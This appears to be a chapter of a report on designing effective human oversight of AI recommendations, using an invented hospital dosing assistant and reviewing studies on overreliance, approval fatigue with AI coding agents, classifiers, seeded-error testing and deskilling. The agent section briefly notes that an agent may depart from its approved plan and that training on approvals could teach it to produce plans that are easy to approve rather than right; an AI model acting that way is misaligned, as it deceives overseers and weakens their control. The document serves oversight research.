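| Clearer displays for choosing vehicles did not help students reject wrong advice | Awkward, since they could compare the display with the map | Awkward, since checking had become easier |

The comparison between passages and explanations best distinguishes the accounts. Explanations took the least time to use but led people to miss the most errors. Someone who attributes missed errors to the effort of checking could reply that reading an explanation isn't really checking, because the group that saw explanations couldn't open the article. That is reasonable, but it implies that material that is quick to use helps only if it lets people verify the answer.

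The vehicle study is a problem for both accounts. Fok and Weld's view is still compatible with it, because people may not verify advice even when a display lets them. The students may have used the clearer display to confirm the advice quickly instead of looking for mistakes, which would fit their faster decisions. This is a guess, because nobody measured where they looked.

The evidence seems to favour combining the two accounts. The verification account explains what a source must contain, and the effort of checking helps explain why people so often don't open it. Together, they support putting a short passage beside each claim, as long as the passage is enough to show whether the claim is true.

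### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments tested specialists making decisions in their own work. The people with data-related jobs came closest, but they rated statements about a shop they had never heard of. Specialists might catch more errors because they know what a source should contain, but they might also open fewer sources because they trust their own judgement. The results for the public can't show which tendency is stronger.

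Participants also faced no serious consequences for mistakes. The vehicle study offered a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars, and Ding and colleagues paid participants two US dollars. According to the cost account, higher stakes should lead to more checking, but doctors making high-stakes decisions also tend to have less time.

The longest experiment lasted two hours. A doctor who opens the sources every day for six months and finds them correct may stop looking, and no short experiment can detect that change. She may instead become more careful if she finds one serious error early.

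For the invented hospital, the most important gap in this evidence is that it doesn't cover out-of-date sources. In the comparison of passages and explanations, the articles were treated as correct, so a careful reader could find every error by checking the answer against the text. The hospital's reading of 28 would pass that check, so these results don't show whether a doctor would notice that it is old.

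## Deciding where a person must approve, change or stop the outcome

Showing a doctor that the kidney reading is nine days old helps the patient only if the doctor can refuse the halved dose and has time to order a new blood test. A human control point gives real control only if it meets five conditions.

| Condition | Question for the designer | How the hospital could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to refuse | Can she reject the recommendation on her own? | She needs a senior doctor's signature to keep the full dose |
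| Access to the evidence | Can she open the records behind the recommendation, and others that the system did not use? | She has no login for the ward system |
| Time | Does her schedule include the minutes a check takes? | She has forty prescriptions to sign before lunch |
| Competence | Could she make the decision without the system? | She has never set this dose unaided |
| An available alternative | What can she do instead? | The order form offers only the half dose or no drug at all |

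To correct a recommendation, a doctor needs the authority to reject it, the evidence to judge it, and an alternative to use instead. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader similarly argues that company employees often have a theoretical right to override a system but no workable way to challenge it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that the person checking should not benefit from approving, and that employers should drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Rewarding doctors for signing more prescriptions per hour, for example, discourages them from checking each one.

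### Four stages at which a person can step in

In 2000, the engineering psychologists Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work that can be automated into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A system can automate one stage heavily and another barely at all. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes their ten-level scale, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that makes every decision without human input.

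| Stage | What the assistant does | What a person could catch | Possible control point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Looks up the kidney reading, the guideline and the trial report | The search left out the ward system, which holds the reading of 41 | A pharmacist approves the list of systems to search |
| Analysing | Compares 28 with the threshold and summarises the trial | The trial report does not mention bleeding | The doctor can strike out a claim and see whether the recommendation still stands |
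| Deciding | Recommends half the dose | The patient had a blood clot last month, so too little of the drug would be especially dangerous | The doctor sets the dose |
| Acting | Sends the order to the pharmacy | The order names the wrong patient or tablet strength | The pharmacist can hold the order until the drug leaves the pharmacy |

Bader argues that if a system has already ranked the options, summarised the evidence and set the default, it has done much of the choosing before anyone clicks "approve". Many designers would put their only control point at the deciding stage, where the doctor signs. By then, there may be nothing on the screen to show that the ward system exists.

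Control at the gathering stage also takes little work. A pharmacist who approves the list of systems once, and again after each change, protects every patient from that gap, whereas doctors who check only at the end have to notice each stale reading separately. But the pharmacist can't learn about one patient's blood clot from a list of systems, so the doctor still has to make the decision.

A person may also need to stop more than a single order. If a pharmacist finds two stale readings in a morning, she should be able to suspend every recommendation that relies on the database they came from until someone repairs it.

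### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

The best field evidence that people can correct a system comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" a call, which means sending a social worker to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a program used county records to calculate a risk score between 1 and 20 and showed it to them. If a child scored 18 or more for risk of removal from home, the program labelled the case a mandatory screen-in, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

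The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the program was introduced.

Workers did use the program. Among cases whose recalculated scores qualified for the mandatory label, they screened in 58% before the program was introduced and 71% afterwards. But when the fault made a score wrong, they often departed from it. They screened in 66% of all cases displayed with the label, but 57% of those that had it only because of the fault. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the others.

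These departures seem to have been sound. When social workers investigated cases in that middle band, they accepted more than half of the underestimated ones for services, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers were much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They still sent investigators to 57% of the families with a mistaken mandatory label, perhaps partly because closing such a case required a supervisor's approval, which made disagreeing with the program extra work. A hospital that wants doctors to catch errors should avoid copying this rule, because doctors who must justify only their overrides have a reason to accept a program's advice.

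De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions helped. The workers had heard the call and could open the underlying records, which showed the correct history even when the score was wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed. The researchers couldn't vary either condition, so they don't know how much each one mattered, and they ask whether workers hired later would do as well. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, which were themselves only a model's estimates.

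The workers may never have realised that a score was wrong. They may have just given more weight to what they had heard and read. This is encouraging for designers because it suggests that people with their own view of the evidence can limit the damage from an error without detecting it.

### Judging first, waiting or asking for advice

A designer can try to make the user form her own view. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt a quick decision and push the person to think:

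1. The user answers first, then sees the AI's advice and may change her answer.
2. The user waits 30 seconds before the advice appears.
3. The user sees the advice only if she asks for it.

The researchers recruited 260 people online and analysed the answers of 199. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. The comparison designs showed its advice immediately with an explanation, and one of them also showed its confidence when it was unsure. Other participants had no AI.

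The first three rows below concern the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | Not applicable |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly over all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Rating of the system's complexity, out of 5 | 2.64 | 2.95 | 3.19 |

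The forcing designs reduced overreliance by a quarter, but people who saw wrong advice still did much worse than people who saw none. Overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that the designs lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. In a hospital whose assistant is wrong 3% of the time instead of 25%, the same two effects would make doctors less accurate overall than they would be without the forcing step. A forcing step therefore makes sense where missing an error is far worse than rejecting a good recommendation.

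For the whole decision, including the replacement ingredient, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. People found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI's advice was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues also found that the benefit was greater among people who enjoy effortful thinking. This was a 15-minute task with nothing serious at stake, so we don't know how large these effects would be in a hospital.

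The three designs did not differ significantly, so a hospital can choose among them on practical grounds. A 30-second wait on each of 2,000 monthly recommendations would take almost 17 hours of doctors' time a month. Having doctors choose a dose before they see the recommendation also takes time, but it records what they would have chosen alone. Mitchell and colleagues recommend keeping that record for later analysis.

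Having the doctor choose a dose before she sees the assistant's recommendation won't expose the stale reading if they both use the same database. She will see the reading of 28, choose the half dose, and then find that the assistant recommends the same. The form should therefore ask for both the dose and the date of the newest reading she could find.

### Information without a recommendation

The assistant could also leave out the recommendation "Halve the dose" and show only the kidney reading, its date and the guideline's threshold. It would then gather and analyse information but leave the decision entirely to the doctor.

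Information can still steer a decision. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes experiments with simulated bail and sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk score led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, although the score did not include a recommended decision. A screen that shows only kidney function may similarly lead a doctor to give it too much weight relative to the blood clot.

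How heavily the system summarises information may also matter. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had people choose job applicants using a dashboard. They recommend showing less heavily summarised data, but their evidence for this is fairly weak. People given highly summarised data spent less time on the part of the dashboard that displayed it, which doesn't show that they chose worse applicants.

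Without a recommendation, the doctor will sometimes misread the guideline in a case where the assistant would have been right. Leaving out the recommendation probably suits decisions that depend on facts the system doesn't have, such as what the patient wants. For a simple comparison with a threshold, the hospital would be giving up what software does best.

### A second reviewer

Some organisations have a second person approve the work instead of changing the interface. Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. The article gives no figures on how many errors this catches.

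The benefit of a second reviewer depends on whether the two reviewers miss different errors. Suppose the hospital's assistant makes 60 wrong recommendations a month and each reviewer catches half of those she sees. If their mistakes are unrelated, the first lets 30 through and the second lets 15 of those through. But suppose half of the errors look odd and half look normal, and every reviewer catches the odd ones and misses the rest. Each reviewer working alone would still catch half, but the second review would add work without catching any of the 30 errors the first missed.

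Out-of-date readings look normal, so a pharmacist who sees the same screen as the doctor will probably miss them too. She is more useful if she starts from different evidence, such as the ward system's own list of results, and sets the dose before she sees the doctor's decision, so that she doesn't treat it as another recommendation to accept.

### When to require a check

A check is worth requiring if the loss it prevents on average exceeds its cost:

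chance of error × chance of catching it × loss > cost of the check

The hospital makes the same calculation here as the doctor did in the previous section, but its loss must include harm to the patient as well as the doctor's extra work.

Suppose 5% of recommendations of a certain kind are wrong, a pharmacist would catch 60% of the errors, and each error that gets through costs $2,000. Checking a recommendation then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $60. If the check takes three minutes of a pharmacist's time and costs $5, the hospital should require it. If each error costs $100, the check saves an average of $3 and isn't worth making. The check breaks even when each error costs about $167.

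The estimated chance of catching an error must reflect how often the reviewer actually catches such errors with the evidence and time she will have. If nothing on her screen can reveal an error, she will almost never catch it, and even a large potential loss wouldn't justify the check. The money would be better spent on connecting the ward system.

The simple rule leaves out the good recommendations that reviewers reject. If the pharmacist wrongly rejects 2% of the right ones, at a loss of $500 each, each check loses another 0.95 × 0.02 × $500 = $9.50 on average. A check is still easily worthwhile in the $2,000 case, but it looks much worse in the $100 case.

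Putting a price on a patient's injury is uncomfortable, and the figure will be rough. But arguing about whether the loss is $2,000 or $20,000 is better than requiring a person to check everything, which implicitly treats every error as equally serious.

### Whether anyone has time for the checks

Because the rule is applied to each check separately, it can require more checks than the staff have time to make. A hospital with several AI assistants might require 200 checks a day, which would take ten hours at three minutes each. If one pharmacist has four hours a day for them, she has to either rush or choose which checks to make.

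Suppose 10 of the 200 recommendations are wrong, and hurrying lowers the share of errors she catches from 60% to 20%. The 20% figure is an assumption, but some drop is likely.

| How she spends four hours | Time per check | Errors caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks all 200 | 1.2 minutes | 2 |
| Checks 80 at random | 3 minutes | 2.4 |
| Checks the 80 riskiest, which contain 8 of the errors | 3 minutes | 4.8 |

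Checking even a random selection catches slightly more errors than rushing through everything, and choosing the selection well doubles the number caught. The hospital could rank recommendations by how much a check is expected to help, so that a large dose change based on a nine-day-old reading is checked before a small one based on this morning's reading.

Even the best of these schedules lets more than half of the errors through. If that is too many, the hospital can hire more checkers, make the assistant more accurate, or withhold its riskiest recommendations. Recording 200 approvals from a pharmacist who has time to check only 80 recommendations would hide the problem without fixing it.

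### Oversight as cover for a flawed system

Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and found that they rarely cite evidence that people can do so. Most of the evidence he reviews suggests that people can't. Police in London, for example, judged that a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override risk scores, but typically to detain people whose scores favor release.

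If oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a bad system look safe. Green's example is a 2016 decision in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it even without the COMPAS score. Green argues that a tool has no purpose if it doesn't change any decisions, and that a court that distrusts a tool's accuracy should bar judges from using it until it improves.

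The proposal would still allow both human judgement and algorithms, but an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

The Allegheny screeners are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Green's argument. He mentions them, but counters with another study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. Much of his evidence concerns predictions of what people will do, which nobody can look up. The screeners were also making predictions, but the fault was in how the program read the county's records, and they could open those records themselves. Oversight is more promising where the person can compare the system's inputs with a reliable source, as the doctor could if given a link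 to the ward system.

His proposal would also work inside a hospital. Before launch, the hospital would have to show that doctors using the assistant make fewer dosing errors than doctors working alone, and that they catch some of the assistant's mistakes. If doctors don't do both, the hospital shouldn't count their signature as a safeguard, even if it satisfies one of the legal duties covered in a later section.

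### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system.

Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. But plant managers had known about the clogged filters that started it, and other people had designed the control room.

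The operators had the authority to act but lacked the evidence, so their control point failed one of the five conditions. The doctor would be in the same position if she approved a half dose without any sign that a newer reading existed. An investigator who checked only the log would see her approval and might not look for other causes.

The official inquiry into Three Mile Island recommended more attention to how people and control systems interact. Bader proposes a record that a hospital can start keeping immediately, showing what the system ranked, filtered, summarised and set as the default, and who approved the outcome. An investigator could then see that the screen showed no newer reading and trace the error to the missing connection. The hospital should also name in advance who is responsible for each stage, so that the doctor is responsible for a dose she could assess and the hospital's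 managers for choosing which systems are searched.

Telling people that they are responsible may not make them more careful. In the experiment with job applicants, Kupfer and colleagues told some participants that the system could make errors and others that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors led people to check more thoroughly, but the reminder of responsibility did not. More checking was associated with better choices of applicant. In the image-classification experiments described earlier, however, calls for scepticism tended to worsen performance. Warnings may have worked better in the hiring experiment because the applicants' data gave people something to check.

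### Approving an AI agent's requests

AI agents make approvals much more frequent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole task. It also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

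People who approve 97% of commands may still be checking them carefully, because nearly all the commands may be harmless. To test whether people catch dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

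An automatic classifier, which blocks risky commands without asking the user, stopped 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while they refused only 6 that it allowed. Having a person review every command too would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a second, human review adds almost nothing for commands like these.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since it used it to justify making the classifier the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a disaster would not have harmed them, and they might guard their own files more carefully. The comparison also doesn't show how often the classifier blocked safe commands. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were the same throughout the session.

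Mitchell and colleagues argue that fatigue is only part of the problem. An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while supervising plans, commands and results that arrive faster than she can read them. They say that as she delegates more, she practises less and so becomes worse at judging the work. If developers then train the agent on her approvals, it may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve rather than right.

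This extends Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to AI agents. The decline within a session is consistent with that argument, but it doesn't show that skills decay over months, because tired people recover overnight. For evidence of the longer decay, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other automation, developers' own accounts and early studies of AI use. They have not tested the feedback loop in training or the combined effect of their remedies.

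Critics might reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions while it is still working. To the suggestion that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, they reply that a tired reader won't use them. Their own proposals include:

- limits on what the agent may do without approval
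- automatic checks for anything that doesn't need judgement
- review of a completed batch of work instead of each step
- explicit verification before a consequential action
- breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues' proposals and Anthropic's classifier would both take routine approvals away from the user, so they have more in common than the argument about degraded overseers suggests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The main difference is that Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to protect the reviewer's skill and attention, which no classifier can do.

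The 39% rejection rate suggests that users engage more with plans than with single commands, though some may have rejected plans only because they changed their minds about what they wanted. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Because an agent can depart from its plan, software should compare its actions with the approved plan and stop it when they differ. Extra controls also add work, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, warns of trade-offs between understanding the system and the user's workload.

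If the hospital turned its assistant into an agent that could search records and place orders, it shouldn't ask the doctor to approve each search. Looking up a result changes nothing for the patient, and fifty approval requests would tire her before she reached the one that matters. The agent should search every approved system without asking, then stop and get her approval once, before it sends the order to the pharmacy. The hospital has to measure whether she still reads that request after six months, and a later section covers the signs that approval has become routine.

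## Testing the interface before release and monitoring it in use

A doctor may have the authority, evidence and time to reject a wrong dose and still approve it. To learn how often this happens, the hospital has to give doctors recommendations it knows to be wrong and count how many they accept. It should do this before release and again afterwards, because a doctor's habits in the sixth month may differ from those in the first week.

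### A test before release

The test should use the doctors who will work with the assistant and the prescribing decisions they normally make. It could run as follows:

1. Collect cases from old patient records and remove the identifying details. Two pharmacists with access to the full records agree on the right dose for each case.
2. Prepare the assistant's output for each case, right in most and wrong in some. The wrong outputs should contain the faults the hospital expects in use, such as an out-of-date kidney reading. The newer reading must be somewhere a doctor could find it, such as a test copy of the ward system.
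3. Keep the share of wrong outputs close to the rate expected in use, and don't tell the doctors what it is.
4. Randomly assign doctors to the finished screen, to the same recommendations without sources, or to no recommendations at all.
5. Ask half of the doctors who get recommendations to choose a dose before they see the advice and again afterwards.
6. Impose the time limits and interruptions of ordinary work. If doctors sign forty prescriptions before lunch, they should do so in the test.
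7. Decide in advance which results would stop the release, and repeat the test after any major change to the model, the search or the layout.

Comparing the interface with the version without sources shows whether the sources help these doctors, which the published experiments can't establish. The test also includes a group without recommendations, to check whether the assistant is worth having.

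Asking doctors to choose a dose before they see the advice shows which errors the advice caused, but it also changes their behaviour. This was one of the forcing designs that reduced overreliance in the 2021 experiment on choosing ingredients. If doctors will see the advice immediately in daily use, the hospital should take the acceptance rate from the half of the test group who saw it immediately.

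### Why trust ratings and artificial tasks mislead

It would be easier to ask doctors whether they trust the assistant, or to check whether they can predict its recommendations. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) examined both shortcuts in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*.

In one experiment, 183 people looked at pictures of meals and predicted whether a simulated AI would judge the fat content to be above a given level. This is a proxy task, an artificial exercise that stands in for the real decision. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation. The AI's explanations were either pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

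| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI: correct when its explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Making the decision: trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Making the decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

When people made the decision themselves, they trusted the ingredient list more but did worse with it when the AI was wrong. A designer who went by those trust ratings would have picked the worse display. One who went by performance on the proxy task would have judged the two displays equally good. The proxy task's trust ratings favoured the better display, but only by luck, since they reversed once people had a real decision to make.

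Buçinca and colleagues argue that a proxy task forces people to pay attention to the AI's explanation, which they can ignore when making the decision itself. Asking people to think aloud may have a similar effect. When 11 people talked through the real task, 8 preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. The hospital therefore shouldn't ask doctors to think aloud while measuring how many errors they catch, though the method is useful for finding confusing labels early in the design.

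Questionnaires seem to be a poor substitute for observing people's decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI accounted for about 18% of the variation in how much they followed its advice. People who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the AI less, so a low trust score may come from the users who check most carefully.

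### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

If doctors answer before and after the advice, the hospital can calculate two measures that Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected by following right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

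Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Suppose doctors make 200 test decisions and the advice is wrong in 20.

| Advice | First answer | Decisions | Right final answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 150 | 150 | Not counted |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 24 | Relative AI reliance: 24 ÷ 30 = 80% |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 9 | Relative self-reliance: 9 ÷ 12 = 75% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | Not counted |

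The doctors were right 162 times alone and 183 times with advice, while the assistant alone was right 180 times. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the person and the AI together do better than either alone, so by that definition these doctors relied on the assistant appropriately.

Yet doctors accepted 11 of the 20 wrong recommendations. In three of those cases, they abandoned a right answer. In the other eight, they had already made the same mistake as the assistant, and neither measure counts those cases. The hospital's stale reading would cause this kind of shared mistake if the doctor and the assistant both looked at the main database. The hospital should therefore report the plain overreliance rate, here 55%, alongside the two measures. Raees and Papangelis also caution that little research has yet tested whether such measures are valid across fields.

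Some measures, such as the switch fraction, do not require a list of right answers. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the user switched to the system's answer. In the example, it is 27 of 42, or 64%. All 27 switches count equally, although 24 were improvements and 3 were mistakes.

A combined score can also hide how people respond to wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But there was no sign that people caught more errors. They overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

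Schemmer and colleagues' experiment shows why the AI's error rate in a test matters. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI's advice was wrong for half of them. People who got the advice without explanations were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with the advice, so the AI looked useless. If they had responded the same way to advice that was right 86% of the time, their accuracy with it would have been about 65%.

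### How many wrong recommendations a test needs

Testing with ten wrong recommendations is too few to estimate reliably how often doctors catch errors. If they catch 6 of 10, the 95% interval for the true catch rate runs from roughly 30% to 85%, so doctors could miss anywhere from 9 to 42 of the hospital's 60 wrong recommendations a month. If they catch 60 of 100, the interval narrows to about 50% to 69%, and they would miss between 19 and 30 a month. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater because decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike, so it is better to give 20 doctors five errors each than to give five doctors 20 each.

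Comparing two versions of the screen takes more cases. The hospital needs about 170 wrong recommendations for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if users catch 45% of errors with one version and 60% with the other.

Including 100 wrong recommendations in the test conflicts with the aim of a realistic error rate. If 3% of recommendations are wrong, the test needs more than 3,300 decisions. Twenty doctors would each have to make about 167, which would take about five and a half hours at two minutes per decision. At an error rate of 10%, each doctor would need to make only 50, which would take 100 minutes, but the frequent errors might make them more careful than they would be on the ward.

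One compromise is to test most doctors at a 10% error rate and a smaller group at 3%. The smaller group will see too few errors for a reliable catch rate, but the hospital can compare how long the two groups spend on each recommendation and how often they open the sources. If doctors at 3% check much less, the catch rate measured at 10% is too optimistic.

### What to log after release

Once the assistant is in use, nobody has a list of which recommendations are wrong. The log can provide clues, but each kind of entry has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one.

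| What to log | What it may reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sources opened | Whether doctors look at the evidence | A date already on the screen needs no click, and an open report may go unread |
| Time before approval | Approvals faster than anyone could read the claims | A long pause may be a phone call |
| Overrides, their reasons and the dose chosen instead | Faults that doctors repeatedly find | A busy doctor may pick the first reason on the list |
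| Later outcomes, such as new test results, pharmacists' corrections, bleeds and clots | Errors that nobody noticed at the time | Many wrong doses do no visible harm |

Doctors should need only one tap to give a reason for an override, since extra work for disagreeing encourages them to agree. The hospital could also ask for a reason after a random sample of approvals, so that neither choice is always quicker. It should tell doctors what it logs and why, because if they think managers will use approval times to judge them, they may learn to wait before clicking.

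### A reassuring override rate

Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 recommendations and 80 are wrong. Doctors override 30 recommendations, and 20 of those were wrong.

| | Accepted | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | 910 | 10 | 920 |
| Recommendation wrong | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

The override rate is 3%, and two-thirds of the overrides were justified. If doctors corrected the dose whenever they overrode wrong advice, and got it wrong whenever they overrode right advice, 930 of the 1,000 decisions were right. But doctors followed the advice in 60 of the 80 cases where it was wrong, an overreliance rate of 75%. A manager could still present the other three figures as evidence that oversight works.

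You can't tell from the override rate whether people missed wrong recommendations, because the rate doesn't include how many were wrong. If only 20 had been wrong, 30 overrides could have caught all of them.

The hospital can estimate how many errors doctors missed by having a pharmacist check a random sample of accepted recommendations. She reviews each one against the complete record, including the ward system, before seeing the assistant's reasoning. In a sample of 100, she would find about six errors. Scaled up to all 970 accepted recommendations, that is roughly 60 missed errors, with a 95% interval from about 30 to 120. Even the low end of that interval exceeds the 20 errors that doctors caught.

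### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that the hospital places in the assistant's output, under safe conditions, to see whether doctors catch it. Because the hospital knows how many errors it planted, it can calculate the catch rate directly. Anthropic used a similar method when it planted dangerous commands among the requests sent to hired testers for approval.

The safest method uses invented patients in a training copy of the system. However, doctors will know they are being tested and will probably be more careful than usual. Seeding errors into live work gives a more realistic result but could harm someone, so it needs several safeguards:

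- Doctors agree to the programme in advance and know that seeded errors will appear, but not when.
- Software stops the seeded order from reaching the pharmacy, and a pharmacist with a list of the seeded cases provides a second barrier.
- As soon as the doctor decides, the screen reveals the error and shows the correct recommendation.
- The hospital excludes urgent cases and any patient whom a short delay could harm.
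- Managers see results for groups of doctors and don't use them for discipline.
- The log marks each seeded error so that it stays out of the patient's record, the ordinary statistics and any data used to train the assistant.
- A named person can stop the programme immediately.

If the hospital can't guarantee the first two safeguards, it should use only the training copy. It should also check whether doctors start to reject correct recommendations more often, because people who expect traps may become suspicious of everything.

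Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40% takes about 95 seeded errors in each period. With 50 doctors, each doctor would see about two per period. A hospital with ten doctors would need longer periods or a different method.

### Alerts that doctors stop reading

Clinicians who see many irrelevant warnings may start dismissing all of them without reading, a problem known as alert fatigue. It is hard to detect from the dismissal rate. Suppose a system shows 100 alerts a week, of which 5 matter. A doctor who reads them might dismiss 97 and act on 3 of the important ones. If she later stops reading and dismisses all 100, the dismissal rate rises by only three percentage points, but she misses 5 important alerts instead of 2.

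The hospital should review a sample of dismissed alerts and remove the kinds that doctors nearly always dismiss for good reason. Anthropic's testers refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, which shows that attention can fade quickly even when the errors are serious.

### Direct answers and later errors

The format of the advice may also affect vigilance. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbot help that gave people only instructions, only answers, or both. Spatola's later article on his research, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), reports that people given direct answers tended to rely on the system more over time. When it gave incorrect guidance, they were less able to detect even obvious errors.

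The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. People who have had several good answers also have some reason to expect another. But "halve the dose" is a direct answer, and a doctor may see hundreds of correct ones before the first serious mistake. The test before release should therefore include some errors after a long run of correct recommendations. Spatola also recommends testing whether users can detect failures after repeated exposure, which for the hospital means testing the same doctors again after several months.

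### Whether doctors lose the skill itself

Lost skill would be harder to recover than lapsed attention, because the doctor would need retraining. The study most often cited for loss of skill is about colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. The centres used the tool only on some days, so the researchers could compare unassisted colonoscopies from before and after its introduction.

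The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% among 648 patients examined without the AI. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, although these were rare in both periods.

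The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may only have changed their habits. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible cause.

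Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the study more favourably in a letter published under the same title. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and focus on others, which is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails. Budzyń's team replied in the same correspondence that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

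A larger Norwegian study did not find the decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used an AI tool. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using the tool and 27.2% after. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise was not statistically significant and almost disappeared after adjustment for differences between the doctors.

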